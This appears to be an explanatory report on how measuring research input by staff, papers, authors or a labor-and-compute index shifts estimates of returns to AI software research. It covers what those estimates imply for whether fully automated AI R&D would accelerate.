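# How the choice of input measure changes estimates of returns to AI software research

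## What do "returns to research" measure, and why does the value one matter?

In the economics of innovation, the returns to research, written r, are the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the research input behind it doubles. Economists have estimated them for whole economies, crops and computer chips. They matter for artificial intelligence because AI developers now hand much of their research to their own models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. If models eventually do all of the research, each improvement would enlarge the workforce that produces the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that such a loop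 could overcome diminishing returns and speed up AI progress through software alone, without additional chips. In the simplest models, the loop accelerates if r is above one and fades if r is below one.

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth of research output by the growth of research input. For AI software, output usually means algorithmic efficiency, but input can mean the number of people, a wage bill, a budget, or a mixture of labor and computing power. These inputs have grown at quite different rates, so data from a single company can give an r above or below one, depending on the measure.

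### Algorithmic efficiency and log points

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute (the computation used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700.

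Growth this fast is awkward to express in percentages, so the literature uses log points, the natural logarithm of the growth factor. A quantity that doubles in a year grows by ln 2, or about 0.69 log points, and one that triples grows by ln 3, or about 1.10. The 700-fold gain over seven years is ln 700 ≈ 6.55 log points, or 0.94 a year, which is a factor of about 2.5 each year.

The estimate of r depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or log points. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while research staff grows by 140%, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) converts to ln 2.4 ≈ 0.88 log points. Tripling is a 200% increase, or ln 3 ≈ 1.10 log points. Dividing the percentages gives 200/140 ≈ 1.43, while dividing the log points gives 1.10/0.88 = 1.25. The second figure is the correct estimate because r is the number of times output doubles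 for each doubling of input.

### The Jones equation

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software in this form:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate, g_A, also called output growth. E is the input, research effort at a given moment. The constant θ sets the overall pace and does not affect r. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

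The exponent λ measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "stepping-on-toes effect" for the losses that occur when people duplicate one another's work and spend time on coordination. With λ at 0.5, doubling the research effort raises the pace of progress by only 41%, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

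The exponent β describes the fishing-out effect. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the same effort yields slower proportional growth as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can sustain.

Returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. Measuring λ and β separately takes long and detailed records, but there is a shortcut to their ratio. First take logarithms of both sides:

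ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln E

Then ask how each term changes over time. The constant drops out. The logarithm of A rises at the rate g_A, and the logarithm of E rises at the rate of input growth, g_R. So

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

On a steady growth path, meaning a period in which efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left-hand side is zero. The two terms on the right must then be equal, λ g_R = β g_A, and rearranging gives

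r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Two growth rates are therefore enough to estimate r, and for AI companies two rough growth rates are often all that anyone has.

Dividing the growth rates can give a badly wrong r when growth is not steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good records. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its research input, the number of tests run on proposed changes, by 23%, which gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to the same data, they got 0.83, which is below the threshold of one. One source of error is a change in the rate of efficiency growth. In the equation above, λ g_R exceeds β g_A when efficiency growth is speeding up, so division understates r, and it overstates r when that growth is slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical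 pace of algorithmic progress smooth enough to make the ratio a reasonable benchmark, though they do not expect that to last if AI begins to accelerate its own development.

### Why the threshold is one

As long as humans do the research, efficiency grows at r times the rate of input growth, and r = 1 is not a threshold. Even a field with low returns can progress steadily if it keeps adding researchers. US productivity is the standard example. According to figures that Erdil and colleagues take from earlier work, it grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of about 0.27.

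Full automation changes this, because the research workforce then becomes a product of the research. Suppose AI systems do all the work and the stock of chips stays the same. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Epoch AI writes this as E = cA, where c is the fixed stock of compute. Putting cA in place of E in the Jones equation gives

g_A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

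Everything on the right side of the equation is constant except A. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates without outside help. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth stays exponential at a constant rate. Since r is λ divided by β, the threshold for self-acceleration is r = 1.

For example, suppose β is 1, so that λ equals r, and the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months. By the end of it, the automated workforce has also doubled. If r is 1.2, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^1.2, or 2.30, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas halves it. The growth rate ends up 15% higher, and the second doubling takes less time than the first. If r is 0.8, the larger workforce multiplies the pace by only 1.74, and the same halving leaves the growth rate 13% lower. Both effects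 apply again at every later doubling.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12.0 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 15.8 months | 12.0 months | 9.1 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 20.2 years | 10.0 years | 5.8 years |

After three doublings the paths are still fairly close, with the slower taking 42 months and the faster 32. Over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the slower path takes more than three times as long.

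Tadepalli states the same condition in terms of the labor needed for further progress. When r exceeds one, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of automated labor, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. When r is below one, each round of progress adds less labor than the next round requires.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap λ − β, which equals β(r − 1). Two fields with the same r can therefore accelerate at different speeds. Chan and colleagues consider a case with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of central estimates from three areas of AI research. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. That λ is high, since Tadepalli and Ord both restrict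 λ to at most one, as the stepping-on-toes interpretation requires. Ord also defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β. His r equals one whenever λ/β does, but the two generally differ otherwise.

Taken literally, the model implies that with r at 1.2, as in the example above, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual reading is that the equation could describe a long stretch of progress well and then fail near some limit. Chan and colleagues likewise note that r must eventually drop below one, because computation has physical limits. An r above one today is a reason to expect acceleration for as long as r stays above one, but the model alone does not determine how long that will be.

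The step from A to E also depends on what kind of efficiency A measures. Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to training. More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable model with its existing chips, but it does not directly produce more copies. To keep E proportional to A, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers scales linearly with those capability gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. E = cA would follow almost directly if A instead measured the compute needed to run a model, since halving that compute would let twice as many copies run on the same chips. The simple model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and Epoch AI warns that it may overstate the case for acceleration for that reason.

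### Research input and its stand-ins

E in the Jones equation is whatever mixture of talent, time, tools and machines produces better algorithms. Nobody observes it directly, so analysts pick something they can count and assume it grows at the same rate as E.

Erdil and colleagues found that the record of output can rarely show which input measure is best, though in principle the best measure should explain that record best. Their US productivity series has 66 yearly observations, but researcher numbers and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the series provides only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. They could not even reject, at conventional levels of significance, the hypothesis that the chosen input had no effect on productivity. A few years of partial figures from AI companies are unlikely to do better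 than seven decades of national data, so the choice has to rest mostly on argument about what research input is.

The stand-ins fall into four families:

- A headcount adds up people, such as a company's staff or the authors of published papers, and gives each of them equal weight.
- Wage-weighted labor counts each type of worker in proportion to pay, so that a senior researcher adds more to the total than a junior one.
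- Deflated spending takes the research budget and divides it by an index of the prices of what the budget buys.
- A labor-and-compute index averages the growth of labor and the growth of compute, weighting each by its share of research spending.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the last two measures should agree in theory. If a company chooses its inputs to minimise costs, growth in total spending minus growth in input prices equals the spending-weighted average of growth in the inputs. In practice, the two measures need different data, and no standard price index fits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly but wages do not.

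The choice of input measure matters because input growth is the denominator of r. For a given rate of output growth, faster measured input growth means a lower r, because more effort went into producing the same gains. r falls below one when input grows faster than output.

For OpenAI, the choice of input measure determines whether r is above or below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use output growth of about 1.1 log points a year, staff growth of 0.85 and compute growth of 1.3. If staff is the input, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, and fully automated research would accelerate. If compute alone is the input, the same output growth gives an r of 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, and fully automated research would slow down.

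Output growth of 1.1 log points a year means that output triples each year, so r is above one for any input measure that grows more slowly than that and below one for any that grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues lacked data on spending shares, so they set both input growth and output growth at ln 3 in a rough calibration, which gives an r of exactly one.

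## What happens to published estimates when the input changes?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. With published papers as the research input, they got a central value of 1.89, well above the threshold for self-acceleration. With OpenAI's staff and compute as the input, their figures imply about 0.96, just below it. The choice of input explains part of this gap, but the two estimates also differ in the years covered, whose research is counted, and how r is calculated from the data.

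### Papers as the input

For the publication estimate, Ho and Whitfill counted each year's papers in OpenAlex, a database that tags scholarly work by subject. A paper counted towards language models if it was tagged as both natural language processing and deep learning. They did the same for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The count is a proxy for the number of researchers and gives more weight to researchers who publish more.

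The output data are much more limited. For each field, they had only the average growth rate of efficiency over a period of years. A single average cannot show whether progress sped up when research effort did, so standard curve fitting is impossible. They instead used a Bayesian method from Erdil and colleagues, a team that included Ho.

The method starts with a wide range of possible values for λ and β. It then gives more weight to values under which the recorded research input would have produced the recorded gain in efficiency, allowing for some chance variation. In Erdil and colleagues' version, the starting assumptions give r a median of 1 and a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, a single growth rate narrows that interval to between 0.82 and 2.42.

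Tadepalli lists a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate. Their central estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Their central estimate for reinforcement learning is also above one but below the figure for language models. Only the language-model interval is known to lie entirely above the threshold of one.

Ho and Whitfill consider it unrealistic that the fitted λ in such estimates is greater than one, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. They hope the estimate of r is still reasonable, because the data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either exponent alone.

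The paper count also leaves out relevant research. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network. That idea drew heavily on computer vision, but the count for language models includes a vision paper only if it also carries the language tag. Adding all vision papers would not fix this, because many are irrelevant to language models. The count also misses people who train models inside companies and publish nothing, so Ho and Whitfill tried another input.

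### OpenAI's staff and compute as the input

The OpenAI estimate covers the period from November 2022, when the company released ChatGPT, to 2025. It needs four numbers. This report calls them the OpenAI example and uses them from here on to compare input measures.

| Quantity | Value | Yearly growth factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.1 | 3.0 | Estimates of training-efficiency gains in language models |
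| Staff growth | 0.85 | 2.3 | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Compute spending growth | 1.3 | 3.7 | OpenAI's yearly spending on compute |
| Compute share | 0.67 | none | OpenAI's 2024 budget, with adjustments |

The compute share is the least certain of the four. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill's more careful calculation, which counted only research staff, included their stock compensation, and covered a broader set of research costs, raised the share to about 75%. They call the range a guess, use the midpoint of 0.67, and note that the share may change over time.

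With these shares as weights, the labor-and-compute index grows by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Dividing output growth by this figure gives r = 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96. This value is calculated from Ho and Whitfill's rounded inputs rather than quoted from their post. The same calculation gives 0.99 with a compute share of 0.59 and 0.93 with a share of 0.75, so r stays below one across their range of compute shares.

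This estimate of r is only slightly below 1, however. If output had grown by 1.2 log points a year instead of 1.1, r would be 1.04. Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate, but they consider the evidence for this quite weak. They suggest that growth may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the simple ratio of growth rates understates r.

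The compute figure measures dollars spent, but research depends on the number of computations those dollars buy. When the price of compute falls, the number of computations grows faster than spending, so using that number as the input would give a lower r.

### How much of the gap comes from the input?

The publication estimate is about twice the OpenAI estimate, and 0.96 lies outside its 90% interval. That interval shows the uncertainty about r calculated on the assumption that papers are a good measure of research input, so it can be far from the threshold even when another reasonable input gives a value on the other side.

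The two estimates also differ in scope, since the publication estimate covers a whole field and the OpenAI estimate covers one company. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, narrow input measures can grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Measuring a single company could therefore account for some of the difference between the estimates.

Ho and Whitfill expect a broader input measure to raise their OpenAI estimate. The company's work often draws on academic research, where both staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Nobody knows how much compute academic researchers used each year, so the size of the correction is unclear. Even a small one could matter. If input growth were 1.05 instead of 1.15, r would rise from 0.96 to 1.05. One argument for leaving academia out is that a university's idea may be of little use to a frontier developer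 until someone shows that it works at a much larger scale. In that case, the company's own resources are a better measure of the effort behind its progress.

The periods also differ. The OpenAI figures cover about three years of very rapid hiring and spending after ChatGPT's release, while field-wide efficiency measurements usually average over much longer. The computer-vision trend in Erdil and colleagues runs from 2012 to 2022, and a language-model study that Tadepalli uses runs from 2012 to 2023. Even with a single definition of research input, a decade-long average may not match the growth of the last three years.

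The difference in statistical method probably works in the other direction. Erdil and colleagues report both the Bayesian estimate and the simple ratio of growth rates for four fields, and the simple ratio is higher in all of them. The difference is tiny for computer vision (1.45 against 1.44) but large for linear programming (1.51 against 1.08). One would expect this from a Bayesian method whose starting assumptions centre on an r of one. If the same holds for language models, the simple ratio would have put the publication estimate above 1.89 and widened the gap.

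The OpenAI example allows a cleaner comparison because only the input changes, while the company, period, output and method stay the same. Using staff alone gives an r of 1.29, and adding compute lowers it to 0.96. On a log scale, that drop is about 45% of the gap between the publication estimate of 1.89 and 0.96. The remaining 55% is the difference between the publication estimate and the one based on OpenAI's staff. Some of that difference may come from counting papers instead of people, but the population, period and method also change, and the published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

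### Papers are not authors

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 uses the number of papers as its input, though it is easy to miscite as an estimate based on the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill describe counting papers as the same approach used in previous work, but Erdil and colleagues, whose statistical method they follow, counted unique authors.

Paper and author counts can grow at different rates. If researchers publish more often, papers grow faster than authors, because a person who writes five papers in a year counts as one author. Larger teams have the opposite effect, because a single paper by ten people can add as many as ten authors.

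Computer vision gives a rough idea of how much the choice of input measure matters. Both studies used OpenAlex, the same two subject tags and the same kind of Bayesian fit. Erdil and colleagues estimated returns of 1.44 using the number of authors, and Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.26 using the number of papers. If efficiency doubled every nine months in both cases, these estimates correspond to input growth of about 0.64 log points a year for authors and 0.73 for papers. Newer data or small changes in the fitting could also explain part of the difference. Both central estimates are above one, and the gap between them is small compared with the width of either interval.

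### Earlier estimates from chess and four other fields

Erdil and colleagues produced their estimates in 2024, before Ho and Whitfill's. Their best data, on the chess engine Stockfish, included 255 measurements of efficiency and daily data on research input. The full fit for Stockfish gave an r of 0.83. They measured efficiency using Elo ratings, the standard scale of playing strength in chess. Based on a rule for how much rating a faster computer adds, they treated an improvement of about 99 Elo points as equal to doubling the engine's compute.

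The fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. The estimate of r has a standard error of 0.15, which Tadepalli converts into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12, a range that includes the threshold. The model had to allow for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved sharply in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

Unlike the US productivity data, the Stockfish data contain statistical evidence that the chosen input affects progress. Erdil and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of no effect (p = 0.004). They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and found that including the input slightly improved its predictions for the rest. The direction of causation is less certain, because developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas, which could push the estimate of r up or down. Erdil and colleagues looked for a suitable correction but did not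 find one.

The Stockfish estimate measures input by the number of tests of proposed changes. Each test uses computer time, and one developer can submit many, so this measure is closer to experiment compute than to a headcount. If the number of tests grew faster than the number of developers, using a headcount would give slower input growth and probably a higher r.

Erdil and colleagues mention two other defensible inputs for computer chess: the number of people working on leading chess engines and the number of researchers working on game-playing programs worldwide. They did not estimate r with either. They used only one input in each of the other four fields, although they say those results are sensitive to the choice of input.

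In those four fields, the input was the number of unique authors in OpenAlex:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 |

SAT solvers are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem whose goal and constraints are all linear, such as a delivery schedule with fixed costs and capacities. All four medians are above one, but only the 90% interval for SAT solvers excludes one.

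The SAT result shows how strongly a slow-growing input can raise r. Efficiency in SAT solving grew less than half as fast as in computer vision, yet its r is more than twice as high because the number of authors barely grew. Working backwards from the simple ratio of growth rates gives an increase of about 0.08 log points a year, against 0.64 in computer vision. The field's tag covers the satisfiability problem in general, so the count may include many people who never worked on solvers. If the number of people building solvers grew faster than this wider group, the true r would be lower.

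The output figure for SAT solvers is also rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining a paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. The result is a plausible guess at the pace of progress, not a direct measurement.

Stockfish's low r can't be attributed to its input measure alone, because the estimate also differs from the others in its subject, data quality and statistical method. The simple ratios give Stockfish an r of 2.4, higher than every field except SAT solvers. Its r falls below one only in the full fit that its detailed record makes possible. These five fields therefore don't establish that counting experiments gives an r below one and counting people gives an r above one.

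Epoch AI puts more weight on Stockfish than on the other fields because the Stockfish data are the best. The Stockfish output measure, which describes the compute needed to run the engine at a given strength, is also closer to what the simple takeoff model requires. The computer-vision figure describes training compute, and the reinforcement-learning figure describes how much experience a system needs to learn. Epoch AI cautions that neither matches the model exactly, so an r of one does not always mark the point of self-acceleration in those fields.

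### Published values and their inputs

Comparisons of published estimates can hide the effect of the input measure. Tadepalli lists most earlier results by field, so the difference between 0.83 and 1.89 looks like a difference between chess and language models. The list includes Ho and Whitfill's publication estimates but not the lower value that their OpenAI figures imply.

Tadepalli's own estimate draws on the same OpenAI staff data but leaves compute out of the input. It uses input growth of 0.86 log points a year, based on OpenAI's 0.85 and a similar figure for AI laboratories generally. Output growth is 0.92, which combines one estimate for the cost of running models with three for training, and the resulting r is 1.07. With the same output growth, r would be 0.80 if input grew at 1.15, the rate for labor and compute together in the OpenAI example.

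The table below lists the input used for each estimate. Every central estimate based on people or papers is above one. The only two central estimates below one use experiments or include compute. None of the values includes the threefold reduction that Ho and Whitfill calculate would apply if compute stopped growing. Ranges are 90% intervals unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Field | Input | Output | r |
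|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | Training efficiency | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | Training efficiency | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | Algorithmic efficiency | Between 1 and 1.89 |
| Calculated from Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI staff and compute | Training efficiency | 0.96 |
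| Tadepalli | AI models | Staff at AI companies | Running and training efficiency | 1.07 (95%: 0.45–2.52) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | Running efficiency | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Unique authors | Training efficiency | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Unique authors | Experience needed to learn | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
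| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Unique authors | Running efficiency | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Unique authors | Running efficiency | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

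## What happens if research input is a count of people?

Counting people gives an r above one in the OpenAI example, whichever group is counted. With output growth fixed at 1.1 log points a year, OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 gives an r of 1.29, and other published headcount growth rates give values from 1.26 to 5.3. The range is wide because a headcount can cover all of a company's employees, only its researchers, or technical staff across the industry, and these groups have grown at very different rates.

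### Published growth rates

Tadepalli takes two of the published growth rates for headcount from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that models how research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. The first is about 140% a year for staff at AI laboratories since ChatGPT's release, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. The second is 110% a year for software researchers. Tadepalli's appendix also gives a rate of 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector, without a source.

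| People counted | Yearly growth | Input growth (log points) | r with output growth of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at frontier laboratories | 140% | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| OpenAI staff | 134% | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Software researchers | 110% | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 23% | 0.21 | 5.3 |

The top two rows agree closely, but they are not independent because Epoch AI's data include OpenAI. Any oddity in OpenAI's staff count affects both rates.

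Tadepalli describes the 110% growth rate as inferred from the working paper's calibration rather than measured. Calibration is the step in which modelers choose values for unknown quantities so that the model fits the data. The inferred rate depends on the other values in the model. If one of those is an assumed r, then the result of dividing output growth by 110% would partly reflect that assumption.

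The 23% figure affects the result most and has the least support. It has no source, so it is unclear which years it covers or which employers it includes in the sector. The r of 5.3 is best read as an illustration of how much a slow-growing count can raise the estimate.

Efficiency grew faster than all four groups, so r is above one in every row, but by a small margin for the laboratories. If efficiency had grown by 0.85 log points a year instead of 1.1, r for OpenAI would be exactly one.

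### All staff or only researchers

Staff counts for AI companies include many people who do no research. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of publicly available data on leading developers, records full-time permanent employees and leaves out workers such as part-time data contractors. For a company like Google, which has many other businesses, it counts only the main AI division. For OpenAI it counts the whole company, including many support staff, while similar staff at Google may not be counted. Companies also outsource different amounts of work, so two companies could use the same amount of labor and report different headcounts.

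Counting non-researchers distorts the estimate of r when their share of staff changes. A constant share has no effect, because r depends only on growth rates. If a company always has one salesperson for every researcher, its total staff and its research staff grow at the same rate.

Suppose a company has 500 researchers and 500 people in sales and support. A year later it has 1,000 researchers and 1,340 others. Its total staff has grown from 1,000 to 2,340, or by 0.85 log points, the same as OpenAI's. Its research staff has doubled, which is growth of 0.69 log points. With output growth of 1.1, r is 1.29 if input is measured by total staff and 1.59 if it is measured by research staff. The first estimate is lower because it counts the added sales and support staff as research effort, although they wrote no algorithms.

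The error grows if the company keeps hiring this way. After another year, researchers make up 36% of the staff, down from 50% at the start. Research staff is still doubling, but total staff growth has risen to 0.87 because the faster-growing non-research staff now make up most of the total.

Hiring could also distort the estimate in the other direction. If the same company had hired mainly for research, total staff would understate the growth of research input. For r to fall to one, research staff would have to triple from 500 to 1,500, or 64% of the 2,340 employees.

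Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be hiring more for sales. According to Epoch AI, sales and related work rose over about a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Job postings are weak evidence about staff, since a single posting can lead to one hire, ten or none. These figures also have little bearing on the growth rate in the OpenAI example, which covers 2022 to 2025. But an analyst who updates that estimate with total staff for 2026 should expect that some of the growth came from people who do no research.

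### Laboratories or the wider field

A count of researchers also depends on whose researchers it includes. AI companies use ideas from the wider field, which is probably growing more slowly than their own research staff. Including the wider field therefore raises the estimate of r, as Ho and Whitfill expected for their OpenAI estimate.

Counting researchers outside frontier laboratories raises r by an amount that depends on how they are combined with researchers inside. Forethought guesses that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software, but says the vast majority are not trying to improve the most advanced systems. In a hypothetical case, frontier laboratories employ 5,000 people, a number that grows at OpenAI's rate, and 200,000 people work elsewhere, a number that grows by 23% a year. Adding everyone together gives input growth of 0.23 log points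 and an r of 4.8. The laboratories barely affect the result because they employ about 2% of the people.

An alternative is to weight each group by its contribution to progress. If the laboratories and the wider field each contribute half, input growth is the average of 0.85 and 0.21, or 0.53, and r is 2.1. The even split is an assumption, since no one has good data on these contributions, but it is hard to believe that the laboratories contribute as little as 2%.

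The choice of boundary also affects what an estimate can predict. An r based on the whole field describes what happens when research effort grows throughout that field. If one company automates its own research, the number of academic researchers does not grow with its AI workforce, and ideas from outside the company keep arriving at roughly the old pace. Using the higher r for that company assumes that its automated workers can replace the outside contribution too.

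Davidson and colleagues model the links between sectors directly, so they do not have to choose a single boundary. In their model, growth accelerates without limit if two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. One is technological, as advances in one sector help researchers in others, and the other is economic, as higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity (growth that becomes infinite in finite time) within six years. Such a model can produce explosive growth even if software research alone falls short of the threshold, so its results do not show which headcount gives the right r for software.

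### Current researchers or all research to date

A headcount measures how many people are working at a given time, but Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. For a count of people, cumulative research is the number of researcher-years since the field began.

The current number of researchers and cumulative researcher-years grow at the same rate if the workforce has grown steadily for a long time, but their growth rates can differ greatly after a hiring boom. Suppose a field's workforce grew by 20% a year for decades and then switched to OpenAI's rate of 0.85 log points a year. Over the first three years of the boom, the number of researchers would grow by a factor of nearly 13. Cumulative researcher-years would grow by a factor of only 3.5, or 0.42 log points a year, because the earlier work would still make up a large part of the total.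 If output grew by 1.1 log points a year, r would be 1.29 with the current workforce as the input and 2.6 with the cumulative total.

The record of output could help decide between the two values of r. If the cumulative measure is right and r is 2.6, efficiency growth should have sped up sharply during the boom. If efficiency instead grew at a constant rate over those three years, the Jones equation supports an r of 1.29. The OpenAI example gives only an average growth rate, so it can't distinguish these cases. Ho and Whitfill suspect that progress accelerated with reasoning models, which would favor a value above 1.29.

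### Forethought's range of 1 to 4

In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that r is roughly 1 to 4 and stress that the uncertainty is high. They compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers.

The main evidence is Erdil and colleagues' estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought gives less weight to their results for other fields, mostly because those fields do not rely on deep learning, the approach behind current AI systems. Forethought also cites a preliminary Epoch AI analysis suggesting that r is at least as high for language models. Ho and Whitfill's later publication estimate is consistent with this.

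The computer-vision estimate measures training efficiency rather than running efficiency, but Forethought thinks the two improve at similar rates. In an OpenAI study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

A rougher comparison uses a survey of many types of algorithm, in which the median improvement on very large problems was 28% a year. Forethought compares this with the growth of computer science in the United States, where programming jobs increased about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, bachelor's degrees 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. All three correspond to growth of around 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

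Repeating the calculation in log points gives an r of 4.4 when the input is the number of programming jobs and 3.4 when it is the number of bachelor's degrees. Most programmers and graduates never try to invent a faster algorithm, so both counts are poor proxies for the number of people who do. Forethought itself calls the assumptions questionable.

Two further arguments raise the estimate by increasing output, with no change to the count of people:

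- Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, multiply the gains from better training algorithms. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as the 2.8-fold gain it cited for algorithmic efficiency. Forethought concludes that including them could raise r by up to a factor of two.
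- New software also lets models do things that earlier models could not do at all, and efficiency figures do not fully capture this. Forethought thinks that including such gains could plausibly double r again.

Applying both adjustments in full to 1.4 would give 5.6, which is above the range of 1 to 4, so that range is a judgment about several uncertain pieces of evidence rather than a single calculation. The second adjustment is especially hard to check. Forethought counts a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as doubling efficiency would, but acknowledges that this unit is hard to define before AI systems can do all of the research.

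A more direct calculation uses Forethought's own estimate that language-model efficiency doubles about every six months, or grows by 1.39 log points a year. Dividing that by OpenAI's staff growth gives an r of 1.6, which is within the range without either upward adjustment. The six-month estimate is a compromise between a doubling time of eight months for training and one of about four months based on the cost of running models. The four-month figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so 1.6 may be too high.

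The report also compares software with computer hardware. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips. The comparison mixes input measures, because the hardware figures use research spending while the software figures count people. Forethought adds that much of the growth in hardware research budgets went to more expensive experiments.

All of these software estimates cover years when researchers' compute was also growing. Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. Tadepalli lists a later estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which also starts from computer vision, of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

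### Arguments for and against counting people

The main theoretical argument for using headcount is that it resembles the workforce in the simple takeoff model. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes that model in terms of a growing number of AI researchers, so the natural historical comparison is with growth in the number of people doing research.

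In Forethought's toy model, every AI system writes one paper a month, and only the number of systems the hardware can run changes.

The comparison with people works only if an additional copy of an automated researcher contributes as much as an additional person did in the historical data. Budgets for experiments have grown as people were hired since 2022, but adding copies on fixed hardware would not add compute for experiments. Tadepalli still uses labor alone for the central estimate because the compute in the model runs automated researchers, not experiments. This keeps the input consistent with the model, but, as Tadepalli acknowledges, the analysis leaves out a possible shortage of compute for experiments.

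Headcount is also more practical to use because it doesn't require data on salaries or budget shares, or an index of what a unit of research costs. Companies and journalists report staff numbers fairly often, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a company database update as recent as November 23, 2026.

Epoch AI collects these staff counts from company statements and press reports, and warns that individual entries are not completely reliable. An error that stays the same each year cancels out of the growth rate, but a change of source does not. If one source consistently reports twice as many employees as another, a three-year series that begins with the lower source and ends with the higher one overstates growth by 0.23 log points a year. OpenAI's staff growth would then appear to be 1.08 instead of 0.85, and r would fall from 1.29 to 1.02.

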